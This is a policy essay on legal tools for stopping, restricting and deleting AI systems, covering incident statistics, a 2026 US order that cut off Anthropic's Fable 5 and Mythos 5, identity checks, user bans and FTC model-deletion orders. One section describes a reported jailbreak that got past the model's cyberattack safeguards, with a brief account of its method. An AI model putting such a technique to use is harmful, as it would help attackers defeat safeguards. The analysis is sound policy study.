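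Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, California's AI Transparency Act, two from South Korea and two from China. Most suspend a service or restrict its use. California's requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older of the two South Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. None of the seven specifies how a company should coordinate a stop across several systems or when it may restart. The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so it understates the powers governments could use.

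### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

In Perez's study of AI incidents, nobody stopped 972 of the 1,213 cases. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the cases using a database summary and up to eight reports for each incident. Perez first removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. If a company withdrew a system after the harm was complete, he did not count that as a stop.

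The other 241 incidents involved a stop. Companies made 76 of these stops themselves. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, a day after launch, when it began posting racist messages. Agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Cloud providers and platforms cut off the system in another 34 incidents. An automatic technical cut-off, the nearest thing to a kill switch, worked in only 32.

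In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 (80%) and technology was missing in 126.

Most of the 506 cases behind the 80% figure have little to do with the bill's emergency power, so the figure supports that power less than it seems to. Only 13 cases involved physical harm. The rest concerned problems such as deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, including by COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. A biased score is unlikely to cause ten deaths, and the company that built the scoring program is unlikely to have spent $100 million on training it.

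The study supports the duty to build a switch more strongly for autonomous systems. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 incidents in which an autonomous system had no available stop. This evidence is still thin, because 23 of those 30 incidents involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

The classification is also less certain than it appears from the totals. The two models gave the same answer in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements using his own judgement and rules he had set in advance, which generally settled doubtful cases against his thesis. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the classification of five.

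One rule did favour his thesis. It classified harmful AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap because the law imposed no duty to remove it, even though no technology can reliably screen for it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. The finding that people rarely stop harmful systems doesn't depend on this rule.

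### When to stop, and when to restart

Officials can do harm by stopping a system too late or by keeping it stopped too long. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of the first danger and also shows how to avoid the second. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and airlines kept flying the aircraft. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people, all of whom would have been saved if regulators had grounded the aircraft after the first crash. China grounded it the day after the second crash, and European regulators did so the day after that. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March, before investigators had established the cause.

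The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again, including new flight-control software. Pilots also needed new training. Airlines lost the use of these aircraft for 20 months, but they eventually knew what they had to do to fly them again.

A blanket stop can last longer than the danger justifies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government then issued a second order with the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

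A shutdown needs regular review because the risk that justified it can fall. Suppose officials think a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in the coming week. The expected damage from leaving it on is $200 million. If a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, or $140 million a week, it is worthwhile. Once engineers have reduced the weekly risk to 1%, the expected damage is only $100 million, and another week's shutdown would cost more than the damage it prevents.

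Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model. Perez recommends that emergency orders lapse after a short period unless the agency shows they are still necessary, and that each order state what must change and who can certify the change. Certification would be harder for an AI model than for an aircraft. Boeing's engineers could find the faulty software and test its replacement, but an AI developer may not know why its model pursued the wrong goal or whether retraining has removed the cause.

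A narrower restriction can sometimes replace a full shutdown. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature by sending a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, while every car stayed on the road. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to disable one capability, such as running code on outside systems, while the credit union keeps using the model to score loans.

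## Barring people from an AI: the US order on foreign nationals of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two new models. Within hours, no customer of any nationality could use either model, although a government can bar certain people from an AI model while leaving it running, which should spare everyone else.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

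Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. He told the company that it needed a licence to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to the two models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export law, that term covers people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States, even if they live there, so it included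 some of Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the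 company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### What the government feared

Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter, but officials and news reports later supplied several. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the administration on 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source close to the company disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that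 officials began by asking it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details.

Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with it. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

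These reasons call for different remedies. A developer can fix a jailbreak and close the accounts of a suspected spy. If the government needs time to secure its own computers, no change to the model will help. None of the reasons explains a ban on Canadians, and the jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal. The order probably singled out foreign nationals because export law was the legal power available, and it distinguishes foreigners from Americans.

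### Evidence, proportion and process

Anthropic first objected to the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested weaker models, and many could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

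Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government published nothing to rebut it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee only that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic's tests covered only the flaws in one report, so they do not rule out that an attacker who got past the safeguards once could have got further on a harder target. According to Fox Business, officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says nobody has found a jailbreak that broad.

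The company also called the order disproportionate, since hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. It argued that no developer could release a new model under the same standard, because nobody knows how to make one completely resistant to jailbreaks. The repair supports this objection. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model. This is a nuisance for programmers, but a much smaller loss than eighteen days without Fable 5. Sources told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that the government had used a blunt instrument instead of a scalpel. But if Anthropic did refuse to make a repair at first, officials had few gentler ways to insist on one.

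Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company of a licence requirement that takes effect immediately. The department often sends such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that no other agency had reviewed the letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they didn't have to approve this letter.

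The legal basis was also shaky. Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, to justify a ban on foreign nationals from every country. Using a model over the internet also may not be an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release, but a customer only sends prompts and receives answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

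The government's best reply is the risk of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original's answers to a huge number of prompts to acquire some of its abilities. That risk would justify a limit on bulk use more easily than a ban that stops a hospital from asking a few questions. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because they have not traditionally covered it. He still considered the order's legal framework plausible on its face.

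No court settled the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore issue a similar order again. Developers now have a reason to join the government's "voluntary" scheme for reviewing models before release, since Kessler told the committee that developers know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

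### Who was innocent?

American users lost the models although the order did not apply to them. At Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, the order covered only some of the developers, who are Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As the plaintiff, Legion had reason to stress the harm, and it could have switched to an older model, but rivals in other countries would have been free to use whatever replaced Fable 5.

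The order targeted foreign users, though nobody had accused most of them of anything. They included the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models for safety at the time. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

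Each group needed a different kind of protection. A reliable nationality check would have spared the Americans, but the British hospitals needed a ban based on a better criterion than nationality. The employees needed an exemption, which Lutnick gave them for Mythos 5 after two weeks. Whether Anthropic was innocent depends on whether it refused to repair the safeguards, which the two sides still dispute.

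### Why a ban on some people became a ban on all

An operator can bar a group without barring other people only if it can tell who belongs to the group. Suppose Anthropic had blocked every connection from abroad, but 4% of its users inside the United States were neither citizens nor permanent residents. It would have illegally served 40 of every 1,000 users in the country. Because it could not tell which 40, it had to cut off all 1,000. A company that faces criminal penalties for each person it wrongly serves, but none for wrongly shutting people out, will usually shut out too many.

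The developer also cannot see many users, because when a business connects a model to its sales software or to an automated agent, the developer sees only the business's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to work out which of their foreign employees and contractors can reach such a model, even indirectly. Doing this carries legal risk, because US law limits discrimination between workers by citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle allegations that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

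Something similar had happened in Italy in March 2023, when the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age check to keep out children under 13. OpenAI blocked everyone in Italy for four weeks, including adults who had done nothing wrong. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Over the same period, more Italians turned to tools that disguise a user's location, which could get around the block.

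Lutnick's list of 26 June avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of sorting individuals. The government can check a few dozen organisations, and each knows its own staff. But a list favours companies that officials already know and trust. Restricting a model before its full public launch also causes less disruption. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 at the government's request, limiting it to vetted partners, so nobody had to give up a tool they had already built into their work.

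### What identity checks cost

Most Americans could have kept access to Fable 5 if Anthropic had known every user's nationality. But to find that out, Anthropic would have had to collect documents from all users, including those it had no reason to exclude.

Anthropic already checks the identity of some users. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, they must photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to decide an appeal. Users who have only digital identification or a temporary paper document will fail the check and have to ask Anthropic for help.

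The company published a new privacy policy covering these checks five days after Lutnick's letter. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic may now also collect citizenship data, "presumably" to comply with the order. A company spokesperson said the checks are unrelated to the shutdown and affect only a small number of accounts flagged for possible violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

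Even with these checks, Anthropic would have needed immigration papers to obey the order. Most US states issue driving licences to some foreigners, so a licence doesn't prove citizenship. A foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident, and the order allowed permanent residents to use the models.

The privacy risk is serious because Persona turns the selfie into a template of the user's face, which, unlike a password, the user can't change if it is stolen. The Next Web reports that about 2,500 Persona files turned up in an accessible location on a government-authorised system, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 over similar worries. People who ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner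 may also stop asking if they have to show a passport first.

Identity checks are easier to justify for a model like Mythos 5, which has few users and weaker safeguards. For a public model, blocking dangerous requests makes more sense than collecting every user's identity documents. Where the law requires checking one fact about a user, a trusted third party could confirm that fact alone. The digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026 are meant to let people prove, for example, that they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth.

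### Keeping children away from companion chatbots

Companion chatbots imitate a friend or romantic partner, and several families in the United States have sued developers after a child's suicide. A ban on children has a better basis than a ban on foreigners, since age is more relevant to the danger than nationality. But a child's age isn't evident online, so the operator still has to find out who its users are.

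California avoids this difficulty by restricting the chatbot's behaviour. Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Act doesn't require an age check. This protects adults' privacy, but it also lets a child avoid the protections by claiming to be an adult.

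The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in October 2025, takes the stricter approach. In its original form, it would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, freezing existing accounts until their owners did so. Many adults would have to hand over identification to keep their accounts, and teenagers could still get around the ban by using an older sibling's account.

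Some companies estimate age instead. OpenAI's software estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether he or she is under 18, and applies teenage restrictions if so. An adult whom it misjudges can appeal by taking a selfie for Persona. This limits the loss of privacy to misjudged adults, though they did nothing to deserve it. Parents could also enter a child's age when setting up a phone. Under a California law due to apply from January 2027, the phone would then pass an age bracket to apps, with no identity document. Parents can lie or forget, but a mistake exposes very little information.

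Regulators can punish an operator that makes no attempt to keep out the people it is supposed to exclude. Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, after finding that it had no working age check although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority had blocked Replika from processing Italians' data in 2023, a ban that also affected adults.

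### Bans for what a user did

A ban based on conduct spares most innocent users if the operator judges the conduct correctly. A Chinese technical standard of 2024 directed providers to suspend users who enter unlawful or harmful content three times in a row, or five times in a day. Providers detect such content with keyword lists and classifiers. Users must register under their real identity, usually through a phone number. This makes a suspension harder to evade than in countries where anyone can open a second account with a new email address, though a suspended user can still run a downloaded model at home.

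Small error rates matter under a rule like this. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and someone sends 100 messages a day. If the errors are independent, about one such user in 300 will reach five false alarms each day. A historian who writes about a forbidden subject will reach five much sooner, because errors will cluster around that subject. Chinese rules require providers to handle complaints, but the provider decides whether it made a mistake. The rules also count political speech as harmful content, so people who have harmed nobody would be suspended even if the classifier were perfectly accurate.

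Elsewhere, companies mostly set such rules themselves. Anthropic may close an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, and the owner can appeal by logging in with the closed account and filling out a form. Lieu's kill switch bill would let the government order the suspension of a single account.

California's 96-hour rule applies to businesses and requires a developer to revoke the licence of a customer that disables AI labels. A developer that doesn't risks a penalty of $5,000 a day. The duty applies only if the developer knows about the change, so a customer who hides it may keep the licence for years. Revoking the licence stops a model that runs on the developer's servers, but for a downloaded copy it only makes further use unlawful. The Act provides no appeal, so a customer who broke the labels by accident can only argue with the developer or sue. The customer's own users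 also lose the service.

### Bans after a conviction

A court can ban an individual from using AI tools after a conviction. In February 2024 an English court barred a man from using AI generation tools for five years without police permission, after he was convicted of making more than 1,000 indecent images of children. *The Guardian* described it as the first known case of its kind.

This ban puts no burden on other users, because no AI company has to identify the offender. Police enforce it by supervising him, and he risks up to five years in prison for a breach. He could easily evade it in private, since many image generators run on an ordinary computer without an account. He had a hearing before the ban, can appeal to a higher court and can ask for changes later, which is better protection against error than anyone else barred from AI gets.

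A broadly worded ban may cause trouble as AI spreads. Phones, search engines and word processors now generate text and pictures, so an offender could break the ban while writing a job application. In the United States, the Constitution may also limit such orders. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media because it blocked far more lawful speech than necessary. A ban on image generators would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on all AI.

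### Rite Aid: a ban on the operator

The law can also bar a company from using AI on other people. From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Employees had filled its database with tens of thousands of entries, many from blurry security footage. When the system found a match, it alerted staff on their phones, and they might follow the customer, search her or call the police.

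The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it generated more than 900 alerts for one person, in over 130 stores across the country. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. False alerts were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not track how often it was wrong. The company disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in only a limited number of stores.

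The 2024 order that settled the case barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photos it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them. If it later wanted to use another automated system to recognise people by their bodies or voices for security, it would have to test the system for errors and bias, tell the people it enrolled, answer their complaints, and shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks.

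The order barred only Rite Aid and named it, so it was clear who was barred. Secret use would also have been difficult, since it would have required cameras in hundreds of stores and staff who acted on the alerts. A breach could have led to court proceedings and fines. Rite Aid had little room to appeal because it had agreed to the terms, but it had been able to negotiate them, unlike Anthropic's customers.

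The order did little harm to innocent parties. Shoppers could buy medicine as before, and Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020. The order gave no compensation to the people whom staff had wrongly accused, and it did not restrain other retailers. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban.

The deletion requirement was harder to enforce than the ban. Rite Aid had bought its software from vendors, so images of its customers, and models trained on them, could be on computers the chain did not control. The order required Rite Aid to tell those vendors to delete the material, but the vendors were not parties to the case.

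## Destroying a model: the deletion orders of the US Federal Trade Commission

The FTC had been issuing model deletion orders for four years when Rite Aid had to delete the models built from its customers' photos. A company that deleted only the data would keep most of what it wanted, because a trained model keeps working without its training data.

### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the company falsely told users that it did not collect information that identified them. In November 2019 the FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from it. The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before, so the order could do it little harm, but the FTC later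 used similar wording against companies that were still in business.

Until then, the agency had let companies keep what they built. In September 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million because YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. According to *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not reverse what the data had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm.

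Everalbum, a San Francisco company, ran an app called Ever that stored people's photos and videos. In February 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to organise photos. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) notes that the feature was on by default, without users' consent. Only users in the European Union or one of three US states could turn it off, according to the FTC. Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. It trained face recognition software on users' photos and sold the technology to businesses under the name Paravision.

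No federal law banned training face recognition on photos. The FTC's case was that Everalbum had deceived people about what it did with theirs. The settlement, proposed in January 2021 and final that May, set deadlines for three deletions, according to the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*:

- Within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, the face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not expressly agreed to them by then.
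- Within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users.

For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, if it told the agency what it was keeping and why. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid no fine.

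The order probably harmed Everalbum less than its wording suggests. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in August 2020, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*, and continued in business as Paravision. The company said it had released a new face recognition model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever. Its business customers therefore had a replacement available before the FTC proposed the order.

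### Kurbo, Edmodo and Ring

In 2022 the FTC reached a settlement with Kurbo and its parent WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that the companies had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parental permission. The companies had 90 days to destroy any models built from that data. Edmodo, which ran an online platform for schools, received a similar order in 2023.

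That year the agency also accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting staff watch customers' private videos and of using the videos to train algorithms. Ring had to delete what it had developed from the videos "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". This exception is odd, because a company can always erase a model. It could reward bad record-keeping by helping a company that no longer knows which of its products used the videos.

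The FTC has not always ordered companies to delete their models. It alleged that Amazon had used children's voice recordings to train its Alexa assistant and misled parents about deleting them. Amazon had repeatedly found that it was failing to honour deletion requests for location data, and each time failed to fix the problem. The 2023 settlement barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models but let it keep its existing ones, although Everalbum had to delete its models for conduct that was arguably no worse.

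### Why a company should lose the model

The rationale is that a company should not keep what it built from data it took unlawfully. Chopra wrote that the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. Fines often fail to achieve this. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser, said in CyberScoop's *The FTC’s biggest AI enforcement tool?* that large technology companies spend $5 million on T-shirts and the real money is in their data and models.

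A model can also go on harming people after the company has deleted its training data. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers who extracted over 10,000 verbatim passages of training text from ChatGPT. Even if a model never reveals the unlawfully collected records it was trained on, it can be used to guess a stranger's illness or religion, and a fine for collecting the records would not stop this.

The legal basis is broad, but no court had tested it when Wilf-Townsend wrote. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Goland's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces the remedy to the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation. The agency can also ask a court for an injunction under section 13(b), and the judge then weighs the interests of the parties and the public. In the Kurbo and Edmodo cases, the FTC also relied on the federal law on children's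 online privacy.

Companies have agreed to deletion instead of fighting it, and Everalbum gave up its right to challenge the order in court. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) does not allow the agency to recover money for past wrongs. A future defendant might argue that deletion likewise takes back past gains. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling does not bar model deletion, because deletion takes no money and prevents future use. His argument is stronger for a model that leaks private data than for a harmless one whose owner profited from a broken promise.

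The same ruling may help explain why the orders multiplied. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the scholarship for Jotwell, suggests that FTC commissioners may have been building a replacement for the monetary remedies they lost. But the ruling can't explain how the remedy began, since the Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum proposal came before it.

### The remedy in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the FTC issued deletion orders against two sellers of location data, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. The same month it settled with the video game company Cognosphere without asking for model deletion, although it alleged that the company had collected data unlawfully. The agency seems to have used the remedy less since its leadership changed later that month.

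A company may end up deleting its models even though nobody has accused it, as a 2026 case shows. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid breached its own privacy policy by giving about three million user photos to Clarifai, which develops face recognition. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas in March 2026. The proposed order forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026), and ComplexDiscovery adds that they have compliance duties for ten years. They paid no penalty. Clarifai deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports.

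So OkCupid paid nothing for breaking its promise, while Clarifai, which had received the photos, lost its models. This result is easier to defend because OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and because models trained on photos from 2014 were probably worth little by 2026. It would have been much harder to defend if Clarifai's customers had still relied on the models.

### One unlawful page among millions

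Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. The agency's orders cover models built even partly from unlawful data, regardless of how much of the data was unlawful or whether it made the model better.

Unlawfully used data can be a tiny share of a large language model's training data. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the FTC's usual wording would have required OpenAI to delete the whole model because of about one token in 11 million.

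Supporters reply that the severity is useful. Ben Winters, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told CyberScoop that the threat of deletion forces companies to keep track of where their data comes from, because a company that can't tell which models used the unlawful data may have to delete more of them. The early orders also seem proportionate. Wilf-Townsend accepts that Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had specialised models, and that much of the models' value probably came from the unlawful data.

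The threat of deletion is harder to justify when any private claimant can make it. Suppose a blogger proves that a developer used one of her posts unlawfully and has a 10% chance of persuading a judge to delete a model that would cost $50 million to replace. A rational developer would pay up to $5 million to remove that risk, even if the post was worth $5. Private claimants have a strong incentive to use this leverage, whereas a public agency can choose not to.

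### A $500,000 gain and an $80 million loss

Suppose a developer adds unlawfully collected customer records to the training data of a model that scores loans. The records raise the model's value by $500,000, and the model would cost $50 million to replace. The model has 3,000 business customers, such as credit unions, and each would have to spend $10,000 to switch to another product.

If the FTC orders immediate deletion, the developer loses $50 million, or 100 times the $500,000 it gained. Its 3,000 customers did nothing wrong, but they lose $10,000 each, or $30 million, which brings the total loss to $80 million.

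However, if most violations go undetected, a penalty that looks wildly excessive in a single case may be barely enough to deter others. If the FTC catches one violation in 100, for example, a developer considering using the records faces an expected loss of 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, which just offsets the gain.

That argument doesn't justify the customers' loss. Their expected loss is 0.01 × $30 million, or $300,000 per violation, but the developer doesn't pay it. That loss deters the developer only if customers can sue for their costs, or if they foresee the danger and demand a lower price. A credit union can't inspect the training data, so it is unlikely to do either well.

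A fine can be adjusted to the chance of detection, but deletion can't. To cancel a gain of $500,000, the fine must equal the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in 100, the fine is $50 million, the same as the cost of deletion, but customers keep their software. If the chance is one in ten, the fine is only $5 million, while deletion would still cost the developer $50 million. Deletion is therefore most likely to be too harsh a penalty for well-known developers, which regulators and claimants watch most closely.

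Fines have their own limits. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and a start-up may have a valuable model but no cash to pay a fine. A fine also doesn't stop a company from using a harmful model.

### Wilf-Townsend's test and Lee's distinction

Under Wilf-Townsend's test, a court would first roughly estimate what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of the value does, deletion is likely to be appropriate. If not, the court would need another reason to order it, such as deliberate lawbreaking or a serious continuing harm. The court would also consider the effect on customers and the public, and whether a milder order would work.

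He compares an honest developer to a landowner who mistakenly builds a few inches over the boundary. If demolition would be very expensive and the intrusion is slight, judges often let the building stand and make its owner pay for the strip of land. If the developer in the example had bought the records from a supplier that vouched for them, it would probably keep its model and pay for the records, but it could lose the model if it knew they were stolen.

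Kaminski objects that putting a value on the data could bring back the problem that deletion avoids. Wilf-Townsend replies that a court only needs to know whether the data's contribution is large or small. That is easy to judge for Shakespeare's works in GPT-4's training data, but harder when a developer fine-tunes a lawful general model on unlawful credit files. The files may be a tiny part of the data yet the only reason a bank would buy the fine-tuned model.

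The legal scholar Christina Lee bases her analysis on the kind of wrong rather than the value of the data. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which Jotwell reviews alongside Wilf-Townsend's article, she argues that regulators have merged two remedies that merely "share the same mechanics". The first takes away what a company gained from data it had no right to use, even if the resulting model is harmless. The second works like a product recall, removing a harmful model from the market whether or not its data was lawful. The Rite Aid order mixed the two, because the complaint concerned harmful use but the order required the deletion of models trained on customers' photos.

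The distinction matters because a recall doesn't require anyone to be at fault, only a pattern of dangerous defects. A regulator can also start with a warning label or a repair before it halts production and orders refunds. A repair might be enough if the loan model rejects people unfairly. But if the model works well and its developer stole the records, there is nothing to repair, and the regulator should aim to take away the developer's gain.

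Lee's main criticism is that deletion often penalises the wrong party. One company may collect the data, another train the model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth use it on the public. Destroying the model can affect the wrongdoer little and burden businesses that used it for something unrelated. She would still allow deletion for egregious offences or very grave dangers.

The two approaches can lead to different results. If most of the value of Clarifai's models came from the OkCupid photos, the models would probably fail Wilf-Townsend's first test, and deletion would be proportionate. Under Lee's approach, it would matter that OkCupid had broken the promise but the deletion fell on Clarifai. Lee's approach better protects innocent companies, but it doesn't settle what to do about the three million people, also innocent, whose faces would have stayed in Clarifai's models if it had kept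 them. Deletion was the only real remedy for them.

### Copies, successors and proof

Like a shutdown order, a deletion order doesn't remove the copies other people hold of a model whose weights have been published. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's downloadable Llama models, since other people have millions of copies. A judge might decide that an order against Meta would be pointless, or that Meta should not escape one by having distributed the model so widely.

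Straub (2023) warns in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society* that a foreign partner could keep a copy of a model its American developer has had to delete, then use it to compete against that developer and against US companies that did nothing wrong.

Before day 90, a developer could also use the old model to build its replacement through distillation, by training a new model on the old one's answers to lawful photos. The new model would not be trained on the unlawful photos but would inherit some of what the old one learned from them. Under the Everalbum wording, the developer could argue that it had not developed the new model "using" its users' biometric information. The Cambridge Analytica wording is wider, because it covers any work product that "originated" even partly from the data. An order that expressly covered models trained on the old model's answers would prevent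 this argument.

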